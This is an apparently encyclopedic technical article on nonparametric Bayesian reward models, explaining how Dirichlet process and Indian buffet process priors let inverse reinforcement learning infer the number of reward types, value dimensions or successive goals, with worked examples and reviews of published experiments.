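# Nonparametric Bayesian reward models that infer the number of value dimensions

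## Rewards, value dimensions and priors with no fixed number

Nonparametric Bayesian reward models are statistical models that infer, from behaviour or stated preferences, both what an agent values and how many separate values it takes to explain what the agent does. Most methods for learning a reward function leave that number to the user, who has to fix it in advance. A nonparametric model has a prior with no upper limit on the number of components, so the number comes out of the inference along with the rewards. (The name is a little misleading. These models do have parameters, potentially infinitely many of them.)

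Nearly all of this literature relies on two priors. The Dirichlet process (DP) assigns each observation to exactly one of an unbounded number of groups. The Indian buffet process (IBP) lets each object have any number of features from an unbounded supply. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed both for general use, and since 2006 a small line of work has applied them to preferences and rewards.

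### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R attaches a number to each state, or in some versions to each pair of state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect to collect: R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. One more quantity matters for inference. Q(s, a; R) is the total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

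Q(s, a; R) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′; R)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that an agent's observed behaviour appears to pursue. An early formal treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always contains many rewards, including every constant reward, which makes all policies optimal and so fits any demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives a less trivial example, in which a demonstrator keeps taking an action that leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at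 any one of these states would explain the choice.

Researchers usually narrow the search by assuming that the reward is linear in some features. In matrix form,

r = Φw

Here r lists the reward of every state, Φ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and w holds one weight per feature. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the features as known, leaving only the weights to find. In one simulated highway that later researchers used as a test, Φ has six columns: one marks a collision, three mark the lane, and two mark the speed. A value dimension is a feature with a nonzero weight, since a feature with zero weight contributes nothing to the reward.

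Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir gave up looking for a single answer and computed a probability distribution over reward functions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that reward. For the latter they needed a model of how people act on their rewards, and they assumed that better actions are exponentially more likely:

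P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; R))

with the sum running over all available actions a′. This is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, and β is its reliability parameter. Suppose a state offers two actions whose Q-values differ by 1. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random. At β = 1 the better action has a 73% chance, and at β = 5 a 99% chance. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product over its steps, because the model has the demonstrator follow one policy that does not change over time.

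The prior on R can encode what the user already knows. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably matter little, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for planning problems with a few goal states. They also proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward minimizes the expected loss of value, averaged over the remaining uncertainty. That result applies to uncertainty about one reward function. If half the demonstrations come from people who want only speed and half from people who want only quiet, a single-reward model will fit a compromise that describes neither group.

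Preference learning, the inference of a reward from choices, comparisons or rankings, needs a different likelihood, since people are now judging outcomes instead of moving through states. The standard choice for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(R(x)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and the reliability parameter absorbed into the scale of R. The choice probabilities depend only on the difference R(x) − R(y). With a linear reward, that difference is the dot product of the weights and the difference in features, so a comparison can give information about a dimension only if the two options differ on it.

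Reward hacking occurs when optimising a learned reward raises its score but worsens the intended outcome. For instance, a highway reward without the collision column would score driving fast through other cars as highly as driving fast around them.

### Three things a count of values can mean

"How many values are there in these data?" is an ambiguous question, and published models answer three different versions of it.

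Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), infer the number of reward types, meaning distinct reward functions that are each shared by a group of demonstrations or people. Their data are trajectories from an unknown number of agents, without labels for which agent produced each one. Each trajectory follows one reward function throughout, and several trajectories may share the same one. An earlier method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues grouped trajectories in much the same way but required the number of groups as an input. In Choi and Kim's model, the user supplies the features, and only the number of weight vectors is not fixed in advance.

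A year later, Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes one expert with one reward function and infers how many columns Φ has. The user provides a list of yes-or-no indicators, and the model builds features by joining them with "and" and "not". In their highway example, the expert drives as fast as possible except near police cars. No weighted sum of "fast" and "police nearby" can express that preference, because the police term adds the same amount at every speed. The reward function needs a feature that is true only when the car is going fast and police are nearby.

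The remaining version concerns successive goals within one demonstration. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), divide the steps of a demonstration among subgoals, each with a reward that is a positive constant at one state and zero everywhere else. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), explicitly contrast their method with those based on reward types, which split the data because different trajectories may come from different experts, whereas theirs explains even a single trajectory piece by piece.

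Recent work on goal switching does not always infer the number of goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent neural network to track which goal is active at each step. They applied it to recordings of ten water-restricted mice in a 127-node labyrinth and recovered three goals, which they named water-seeking, homing and exploration. They set the number of goals themselves. The fit to held-out data kept improving as they allowed more goals, but they chose three because the gains flattened from four onwards and an earlier method had reported its main results at three. They did not use the nonparametric alternatives, which they said "scale poorly".

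A toy case keeps the three counts apart. Suppose drivers care about at most two things, a short trip and a quiet road, and that they fall into three groups:

| Group | Weight on a short trip | Weight on a quiet road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The three groups have different reward functions, so there are three reward types. But C's reward is the sum of A's and B's, so two columns of Φ are enough to write down all three, and there are only two value dimensions. If each of K features is either present or absent, there can be up to 2ᴷ types, so ten dimensions could generate 1,024 types. There can also be fewer types than dimensions. If every driver belonged to group C, there would be one type and still two dimensions.

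A person's goals can also change over time. A driver who hurries to work and later takes the quiet road home has weights (1, 0) on speed and quiet for the first part of the day and (0, 1) for the rest. A driver from group C weighs both considerations at every junction. The two may well use the same roads on some days, even though the commuter has two goals in sequence and the C driver has one goal with two parts.

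### The Dirichlet process, by way of a restaurant

The easiest way into the DP is a seating scheme called the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins named it after the apparently infinite capacity of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Customers stand for observations, such as demonstrations, and tables stand for groups. With concentration parameter α, the number that controls how readily new groups appear:

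1. The first customer sits at the first table.
2. Customer i joins an occupied table with probability m / (i − 1 + α), where m is the number of people already sitting there.
3. With the remaining probability, α / (i − 1 + α), customer i starts a new table.

At α = 1, the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2, and if they sit together, the third joins them with probability 2/3. All three therefore share a table with probability 1/3. Each of the three ways to seat a pair and a loner has probability 1/6, as does the arrangement in which all three sit apart. The pair-and-loner arrangements are equally likely even though the customers arrived in a particular order. This property, called exchangeability, holds for any number of customers. Large tables attract more customers, which Teh describes as a rich-gets-richer effect in the encyclopedia entry *Dirichlet Process*.

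To turn seating into a reward model, the modeller draws a reward function for each new table from an ordinary prior on rewards, called the base distribution. The Boltzmann likelihood then describes how everyone at the table behaves given that reward function. In Choi and Kim's model of multiple reward functions, the base distribution is an independent normal distribution on each weight.

The scheme looks arbitrary, but it follows from a quite conventional model. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, start with a mixture of K groups, where K is fixed, and give the unknown group proportions a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α/K for each group. (The Dirichlet distribution is the standard prior for a list of proportions that add up to 1.) After averaging over the proportions, observation i joins group k with probability

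(m + α/K) / (i − 1 + α)

where m is again the number already in that group. Now let K grow without limit. For an occupied group the α/K term vanishes, which leaves m / (i − 1 + α). For any single empty group the probability shrinks to zero. But the number of empty groups grows at the same rate, and together they keep a probability of α / (i − 1 + α). That is the restaurant rule. A modeller who uses the DP is in effect using an ordinary mixture with far more groups than data, and ignoring the labels on the empty ones.

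Formally, a draw from a DP is a probability distribution G, here over reward functions. Given a base distribution H, G follows DP(α, H) if, for every way of dividing the space into finitely many regions, the probabilities that G gives those regions follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α times the H-probability of each region. Such a G always consists of separate spikes, even when H is smooth, so repeated draws from G land on exactly the same reward functions, and draws that share a reward function form a group. Teh also gives a way to construct the spikes by breaking up a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, drawn from a Beta(1, α) distribution. Each later piece is a new random fraction, drawn from the same distribution, of what is left, and the process continues forever. The lengths of the pieces are the sizes of the groups, and each piece gets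 a reward function drawn from H. A small α makes the first pieces long, so a few groups dominate.

The original papers use the same Greek letters for different quantities. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the demonstrator's reliability. Choi and Kim write η for reliability and α for concentration, while Michini and How write α for reliability and η for concentration.

### The Indian buffet process

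Griffiths and Ghahramani point out the limit of any DP mixture: each object can belong to only one class. A driver from group C has to sit at a table of her own, although she shares something with A and something with B. Their alternative is a prior on binary tables, with one row per object, one column per feature, and a 1 wherever the object has the feature. Their metaphor is an Indian lunch buffet with infinitely many dishes, where customers are objects and dishes are features:

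1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. Customer i goes along the dishes that earlier customers have tried and takes each one with probability m / i, where m is the number of people who took it before.
3. Customer i then tries some new dishes, a Poisson number with mean α / i.

In the printed example, with α = 10, the first customer tried 17 dishes. The second tried 7 of those and 3 new ones. The third tried 3 dishes that both earlier customers had tried, 5 that only the first had tried, and 2 new ones, for a total of 22 different dishes across the three customers.

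This process, too, is the limit of a finite model. Take K features and give feature k its own probability π of turning up in any object, drawn from a Beta(α/K, 1) distribution. Unlike the group proportions in a mixture, these probabilities need not add up to 1, so one object can have several features or none. After averaging over π, and with i − 1 objects already in the table, object i has feature k with probability

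(m + α/K) / (i + α/K)

As K grows, this probability tends to m / i for a feature that an earlier object already has, and is roughly α / (K i) for an unused feature. There are about K unused features, and object i gains each one independently with a very small probability, so the number it gains has a Poisson distribution with mean α / i in the limit.

The order of the objects does not matter here either, as long as one ignores the order of the columns. Any customer could have come first, so every object has a Poisson number of features with mean α. At α = 1, each object has a 37% chance of having no features. If the objects are people and the features are values, this is an odd assumption, and a modeller might want a larger α for that reason alone, even though it produces more features overall.

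*A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011), an accessible introduction to both priors, gives the mean number of new dishes per customer as α/N, where N is the total number of customers. This can mislead implementers, because in the sequential scheme the mean for the i-th customer has to be α/i. If each of the N customers tried α/N new dishes on average, the expected total would stay at α however many customers came. The α/N rate is correct in the sampling algorithms, which use exchangeability to treat each object in turn as if it had arrived last.

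The binary table records only which features an object has. A separate table of weights records how much each feature matters, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives each object's weighted features. In the driver example, all the non-zero weights are 1, so the two tables are identical, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

### How many to expect before seeing any data

Both schemes give the expected count almost at once. Under the DP, observation i starts a new group with probability α / (α + i − 1), whatever the earlier observations did. Adding these up over n observations gives

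expected number of groups = Σ α / (α + i − 1), for i from 1 to n

For 20 observations this comes to about 3.6 groups at α = 1 and about 8.5 at α = 5.

Under the IBP, object i introduces a Poisson number of new features with mean α / i. A sum of independent Poisson counts is again Poisson, and the means add:

expected number of features = α (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The sum in brackets is the Nth harmonic number. For 100 objects at α = 1 the answer is about 5.2 features.

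| Observations or objects | DP groups, α = 1 | DP groups, α = 5 | IBP features, α = 1 | IBP features, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 15.7 | 5.2 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 7.5 | 37.4 |

At α = 1 the two priors add groups and features at the same average rate, because α / (α + i − 1) then equals 1 / i. At larger values the IBP adds more on average, because one object can bring in several features while one observation can add at most one group. Setting α = 5 therefore favours complexity much more strongly in an IBP than in a DP, so a value from a paper that used one prior does not carry over to the other.

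Both counts grow roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, and textbooks often replace the exact sum for the DP with α log n. This approximation is poor for small samples. At n = 20 and α = 5 it gives 15, but the exact value is 8.5, even though these values meet the condition Gershman and Blei state for using it. Teh's approximation, α log(1 + n/α), gives 8.0. There is little reason to use either approximation, since the exact sum takes one line of code.

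An average also hides how much the prior rules out. *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2025) sets out the whole distribution of the number of DP groups:

P(k groups among n observations) = s(n, k) αᵏ Γ(α) / Γ(α + n)

where s(n, k) is an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind (the number of ways to arrange n items in k cycles) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. As α goes to zero all the probability moves to a single group, and as α goes to infinity every observation gets its own. The values in between are instructive. With 20 demonstrations, the prior probability that everyone shares one reward function is 5% at α = 1. At α = 5 it is about 1 in 42,500. Somebody who picks α = 5 because eight or nine groups sounds reasonable has also, perhaps without noticing, all but excluded the hypothesis that there is only one.

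The number of features under the IBP follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. For 100 objects at α = 1, the prior gives a 93% chance of between two and nine features, which is a fairly wide range.

Analysts can also run the calculation backwards, from an expected number of clusters to α. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) describes a procedure in which analysts state how many clusters they expect among the units they have, and how uncertain they are. The procedure converts these two judgments into a gamma distribution for α, so the data can still revise α. The conversion has to take the sample size into account. An analyst who expects three reward types among 20 demonstrations would want α near 0.72, but the same α implies nearly six types among 1,000 demonstrations. An analyst who believes there are about three kinds of people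 in the world therefore has to use a lower α for a larger sample.

### Exclusive groups or overlapping features

The choice between the priors comes down to whether the things the model counts exclude one another. The three systems that count reward types, value dimensions and successive goals make that choice for different kinds of customer:

| What the model counts | What plays the customer | Prior | System |
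|---|---|---|---|
| Reward types | Whole demonstrations | DP | Choi and Kim on multiple reward functions |
| Value dimensions | Simple indicators, which combine into features | IBP | Choi and Kim on feature construction |
| Successive goals | Single pairs of state and action | DP | Michini and How |

The customer column matters because the expected number of features or subgoals depends on what each model counts as a customer. In Choi and Kim's feature model, the rows of the binary table are indicators such as "speed is high" or "police within two spaces", so the harmonic number in the expected count depends on how many indicators the user wrote down, not on the number of demonstrations. In Michini and How's model, each step of a demonstration is a customer, so a long recording has a larger expected number of subgoals under the prior than a short one, regardless of content. Their prior is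 also exchangeable, which means it ignores the order of the steps. This lets the model handle tasks that end where they began, but nothing in it makes neighbouring steps likely to share a goal.

A DP fits when each demonstration has one source and the sources have little in common, such as two firms whose drivers follow different rule books. It can also represent overlapping values, but only by using a separate group for every combination. Each group draws its reward independently from the base distribution, so data on how much group C values a quiet road does not improve the estimate for group B. With ten underlying dimensions and a few hundred demonstrations, most combinations would turn up rarely or not at all. An IBP over people pools that information, because everyone who has a feature contributes evidence about it. It can also reproduce exclusive groups, as the special case in which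 every row of the table contains exactly one 1, although the prior does not favour that pattern.

People's values probably overlap more often than they exclude one another, which is a reason to use the IBP for value dimensions. However, its results are harder to pin down, because several sets of columns may explain the same choices about equally well. In an example from psychology, Gershman and Blei applied an IBP factor model to the scores of 234 people on 13 reasoning tasks. Most of the weight in the resulting histogram lay between four and seven factors. A DP also gives a distribution over counts, and with either prior the most probable number can be wrong even when there is plenty of data.

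Both priors assume that the customers are interchangeable before anyone looks at their behaviour. This assumption can be dropped where it is clearly false, for instance because some options are variants of one another. *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process* (Miller, Griffiths and Jordan, 2008) places the objects on a known family tree, so that close relatives tend to share features. It reduces to the ordinary IBP when all the branches meet at the root.

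## Counting distinct reward functions in demonstrations

Choi and Kim's 2012 Dirichlet process model is the best-known method for counting reward types. Later papers call it DPM-BIRL, for Dirichlet process mixture Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and several use it as a baseline. It takes a set of unlabelled trajectories, a model of the environment and a list of reward features, and returns many samples, each of which divides the trajectories into groups and assigns a reward function to each group. The number of groups varies from sample to sample, so the samples also give a distribution over that number.

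### How DPM-BIRL works

DPM-BIRL groups M trajectories by the restaurant rule, draws a vector of reward weights rₖ for each group k from the normal base distribution, and applies the Boltzmann-rational likelihood to every action, with η as the reliability parameter. If c stands for the grouping and r(m) for the weights of trajectory m's group, the posterior is

P(c, r₁, r₂, … | data) ∝ P(c | α) × Π P(rₖ) × Π P(Xₘ | r(m))

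where the first product runs over groups and the second over trajectories. No formula gives this distribution directly, because the normal prior and the Boltzmann likelihood do not combine into anything standard. Choi and Kim sample from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which keeps proposing changes and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it visits every configuration in proportion to its posterior probability. One pass of their sampler reassigns every trajectory and then adjusts every reward function.

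To reassign a trajectory, the sampler takes it out of its group and proposes a destination by the restaurant rule, with the group sizes and α as weights. If the proposal is a new group, the sampler draws a fresh reward function from the normal prior. It then accepts the move with probability

min(1, P(X | proposed reward) / P(X | current reward))

Over many repetitions, the trajectory spends time in each option in proportion to prior weight times likelihood. Suppose nine other trajectories sit in group A, with six members, and group B, with three, and that α = 1:

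| Option | Prior weight | Log-likelihood of the trajectory | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | −20 | 19% |
| Group B | 3 | −18 | 72% |
| New group | 1 | −19 | 9% |

Group A has twice the prior weight of B, but the trajectory is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under B's reward. The sampler reproduces the percentages in the table without computing them. If the trajectory is in A, the sampler proposes B 30% of the time and always accepts. If it is in B, the sampler proposes A 60% of the time but accepts only 13.5% of those proposals, so the trajectory moves back to A about 8% of the time. The two rates balance when B is 3.7 times as probable as A, as in the table.

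Group sizes often matter less than they do in this example. If one reward function's log-likelihood is only 0.1 higher for each action in a 40-step trajectory, its total advantage is 4, which makes the trajectory about 55 times as likely. The last row of the table also somewhat overstates the chance of starting a new group, since −19 comes from a single random draw. Most random reward functions fit a given trajectory badly, so the sampler may reject many proposals for a new group even when the prior includes a suitable reward function.

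The other half of the pass adjusts each group's weights. Let f(r) be the prior probability of r times the likelihood of every trajectory in the group. The sampler proposes

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(r) + τε

where ε is standard normal noise and τ sets the step size. This is a Langevin step, a random walk that drifts uphill towards rewards that explain the group better. The drift makes some moves easier in one direction than in the other, so the acceptance probability includes a correction:

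min(1, f(r*) g(r*, r) / (f(r) g(r, r*)))

Here g(x, y) is the density of proposing y from x, a normal distribution centred on x + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(x). The paper's printed formula for g has x − y where this definition requires y − x, so copying it into code would introduce a sign error. Each new candidate reward also requires solving the MDP again for its Q-values, which presumably takes most of the computing time.

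### Predicting the next trajectory

Once the sampler has run, DPM-BIRL can estimate the reward function behind a new trajectory without starting over. Before using the new data, it assigns each existing group a probability of nₖ/(α + M), where nₖ is the group's size and M is the number of earlier trajectories. The remaining α/(α + M) is the probability that the new trajectory follows a reward function not seen before. At α = 1, this probability is 10% after nine trajectories and 1% after 99, and it could in principle make an agent that plans with the model more cautious. Because it depends only on α and M, it is 1% after 99 trajectories whether they came from one group or forty, although forty groups would give most people a stronger reason to expect a new one.

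The main competing method at the time, from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, reserves no probability for a new cluster. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster under the current rewards and refitting each cluster's reward to its likely members by maximum likelihood. A new trajectory then gets a weighted average of the existing rewards, even if the person who produced it has goals unlike any in the data.

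Choi and Kim's own estimate for a new trajectory uses a shortcut. An exact calculation would average the likelihood over all the reward functions in the prior. They replace that average with a single reward r̂, the one that fits the new trajectory best once the prior has had its say:

E[r | new trajectory] ≈ (1/Z) [α P(X | r̂) r̂ + mean over samples of Σ nₖ P(X | rₖ) rₖ]

with Z making the coefficients add up to 1. This saves another round of sampling, but it usually overstates the case for an unseen reward, since r̂ has already adapted to the trajectory that it then has to explain. A user who wants the probability that someone is new, and not just a serviceable reward estimate, should do the averaging.

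### Gridworlds, highways and Mario

Choi and Kim compared DPM-BIRL with the EM method and with ordinary Bayesian IRL run separately on each trajectory. Their main measure was the expected value difference (EVD), which is how much value under the true reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward.

The simplest test of DPM-BIRL uses an 8 × 8 grid with one feature for each of its sixteen 2 × 2 blocks. In each of ten random instances, three agents had their own reward functions, with each weight nonzero with probability 0.2. With only a few 40-step trajectories per agent, grouping was unreliable and neither clustering method did much better than separate fitting. With more data, both outperformed separate fitting, and DPM-BIRL did better than the EM method whether EM was allowed three, six or nine clusters. DPM-BIRL also converged in much less computing time, since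 the EM method solves several complete IRL problems in every iteration.

The highway test uses the six features described earlier (collision, three lanes, two speeds). One simulated driver prefers the left lane at high speed and avoids collisions. Another is the same except for preferring the right lane, and the last prefers low speed and likes to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The results are averages over ten data sets:

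| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL | 0.52 | n/a | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

Separate Bayesian IRL estimates each reward from 40 steps, while DPM-BIRL can use about 120 by grouping a driver's trajectories, and its EVD is about a third lower. This difference measures the benefit of pooling short demonstrations. It is weak evidence about the number of reward functions, because a model that split one driver's three trajectories into a group of two and a group of one would keep much of the benefit. The difference would probably also shrink with longer demonstrations, as each trajectory became enough to determine its own reward.

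The EM rows show that bad grouping can be far worse than no grouping. When allowed exactly the right number of clusters, the EM method used only 2.2 on average, so it often merged drivers, and its EVD was almost nine times that of separate fitting. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Doubling the limit to six raised the number of occupied clusters to 3.1, the same as DPM-BIRL with a normal prior. A generous limit therefore gave much of the benefit of the nonparametric prior on this problem, although the EVD stayed higher and varied a lot between data sets. For someone who only wants good policies, having too many groups seems to do much less harm than having too few.

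Inferring about three groups from nine trajectories is weak evidence by itself, because under a Dirichlet process prior with α = 1 the expected number of groups is already 2.8 before any data are observed. Whether the trajectories are grouped correctly is better evidence. DPM-BIRL's groups matched the true drivers with an F-score of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla, 2026) describes a reimplementation that always inferred the correct number of types, three, but put many trajectories in the wrong groups.

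The last experiment used the video game *Mario Bros*, with eight features and twelve trajectories from four players. The expert collects coins and kills enemies, the coin collector and the enemy killer each do only one of these, and "speedy Gonzales" does neither. Since Choi and Kim had a simulator but no table of transition probabilities, they used an IRL method that does without one. DPM-BIRL found five clusters:

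| Cluster | Members | Weight on killing an enemy | Weight on collecting a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 expert, 1 coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1 enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| 5 | 3 speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Choi and Kim count one error, the coin collector's trajectory that was placed in the expert's cluster. But the enemy killer's trajectories are also split between two clusters, so there are five clusters for four players. The learned rewards still make sense as descriptions of play. An agent following cluster 2's reward collected about 21.6 coins and killed 1.6 enemies per level, while an agent following cluster 3's reward collected 7.6 coins and killed 2.8 enemies. The EM method did worse even after 100 restarts, ending with three clusters whether it could use four or eight.

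These four players' styles are the four combinations of liking or disliking two things, so on these features there are four reward types but only two value dimensions. DPM-BIRL cannot represent that structure, so it estimates the coin weight separately in every cluster.

A year before DPM-BIRL, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) shared information across demonstrations without counting distinct reward functions. They gave each trajectory its own reward function but drew all of them from a common prior, which they also estimated from the data. This avoids wrongly grouping demonstrations that have different reward functions, but it does not identify which demonstrations belong together.

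### Goals that change within a demonstration

Michini and How's subgoal model lets the reward change partway through a demonstration. Since each subgoal is a single state, the method chooses among states instead of searching a continuous space of weights. On simple examples, it performed about as well as other IRL algorithms. Michini and How argue that it saves the most computation when there are many states and few demonstrations.

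However, their prior ignores the order of the steps. In a 40-step demonstration with 20 steps for each of two subgoals, a single switch halfway through has the same prior probability as a switch after every step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) points out that such models tend to create redundant states and jump rapidly between them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

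Surana and Srivastava (2014) addressed this with a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. Their model is a hidden Markov model, in which the current goal determines the probabilities for the next goal, and each goal has its own reward function. "Hierarchical" means that all goals draw their successors from one shared and unbounded list. "Sticky" means that each goal gets a bonus κ for following itself, so that the expected probability of staying with a goal is

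(αβ + κ) / (α + κ)

where β is that goal's overall share and α is a concentration parameter. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a model without the bonus stays put with probability 0.2 and changes goals after 1.25 steps on average. Setting κ = 9 raises the probability to 0.92 and the average stretch to 12.5 steps. The number of goals remains open, but the user now has a further parameter that affects it, since a stickier model needs stronger evidence before it creates a goal for a short stretch of odd behaviour. The inference is also expensive. Zhu and colleagues warn that it could be intractable even for finite problems of moderate size.

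Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) used a beta process so that demonstrations could share goals without all having the same ones. Averaging over how popular each skill is turns this into the Indian buffet process, where the customers are demonstrations and the dishes are skills, each with its own reward function. Every demonstration uses some subset of the skills and switches among them. If one driver overtakes and parks while another refuels and parks, both parking segments are used to infer a single parking reward. Because each skill has an entire reward function and the driver pursues only one at a time, the number of skills is a count of successive goals, not of value dimensions as a buffet prior would usually suggest.

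Some researchers doubt that goals switch abruptly. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) model an animal's reward as a blend of a few "goal maps" whose weights drift smoothly over time, which is closer to a set of value dimensions with changing weights. Zhu and colleagues compared this approach with their own, in which an animal switches between a fixed number of discrete goals, on recordings of mice in a labyrinth. Their model predicted held-out behaviour better, both for thirsty mice and for mice with free access to water. Switching doesn't explain all of this advantage, because in a simulated test their method already did better when both models had only one goal.

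A better fit does not establish the number of goals, however a model handles switching. Sheng and colleagues applied their recurrent model to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The held-out log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one goal to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six, and was still rising. With four goals, the segments corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. With five or more, the segments became very short, and the additional goals captured brief gripper adjustments. Choosing the number of goals by held-out fit alone would have kept these additions because they improved prediction.

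### Neural networks and maximum entropy

The models so far depend on features that somebody chose in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the linear reward with a two-part neural network. A base network with five hidden layers, shared by all reward types, turns the raw description of a state into a vector of learned features. Each type has its own linear function of those features. The restaurant rule still determines the number of types, and each new type adds a linear function on top of the same base.

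Full posterior sampling over so many network weights would be very slow, so Bighashdel and colleagues used a single estimate of the weights and sampled only the assignments. They tried two ways of sampling them. The first computes the probability of each existing group and of a new one, as in the worked example above, and picks a group at random according to those probabilities. The second uses the proposal and acceptance rule from DPM-BIRL. The first takes longer per iteration but converges in fewer iterations, and it was faster overall.

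The shared base network partly offsets a weakness of the Dirichlet process, which draws each type's reward independently. Two of the three test environments are 32 × 32 grids in which each cell is one of three kinds, depending on the coloured objects nearby. The reward functions assign the values +5, 0 and −10 to the three kinds in all six possible orders. Three indicator features are enough to express all six reward types, and the base network can learn such features from everyone's demonstrations together.

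On these grids, both versions had a much lower EVD than DPM-BIRL and the EM method. That comparison mostly shows the value of a nonlinear reward, since the two older methods cannot express the rules in terms of the raw features. A fairer test of inferring the number of reward types kept the network but fixed that number at two or five, while the true number ranged from one to six. Performance suffered when the fixed number was too low or too high, whereas the adaptive versions were much less sensitive to the true number. The adaptive versions still needed α to be tuned. With three true types, the best results came at α between 0.5 and 1, and larger values produced more types and a higher EVD.

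A separate line of work replaces the step-by-step Boltzmann rule with maximum entropy IRL, in which the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The two models can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Suppose three routes have equal reward, and one branches off at the first junction while the other two separate at a later one. The step-by-step rule gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, only because of where the junctions are, while maximum entropy gives each a third. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), by Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, combines maximum entropy with clustering into an unknown number of groups.

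*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) formulates the whole task as one optimisation problem. Each cluster's reward must reproduce the average features of its demonstrations, and the objective favours high entropy in the distribution over trajectories and low entropy in the distribution over clusters. The cluster term keeps the number of clusters down, since two equal clusters have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a single cluster has zero. This penalty replaces the Dirichlet process prior, so the final problem has no concentration parameter. The method returns a single grouping, with no distribution over the number of groups.

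Arora and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions. They had seen workers on a processing line use two techniques, either picking up and inspecting single onions or rolling many at once to look for blemishes. The method found two clusters in most of its five runs per setting and one cluster in a few, and its learned rewards lost less value than DPM-BIRL's. The effect on sorting is harder to judge because the two methods differed by only one onion for each technique. Out of 12 blemished onions, the expert removed 4 by inspection and 8 by rolling. The policies from their maximum entropy method removed 3 and 6, and DPM-BIRL's removed 2 and 5.

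The bias that motivates this approach probably distorts the learned rewards more than the estimated number of reward functions. When a sampler chooses between two groups for a trajectory, the trajectory passes the same junctions under both, so much of the distortion should cancel.

### The case for choosing the number by hand

Zhu and colleagues see no defect in fixing the number of goals, because it lets researchers use their expertise and scientific interests to decide how abstract the description should be. Whether a mouse's search for water and its exploration count as one goal or two may depend on what the study is about.

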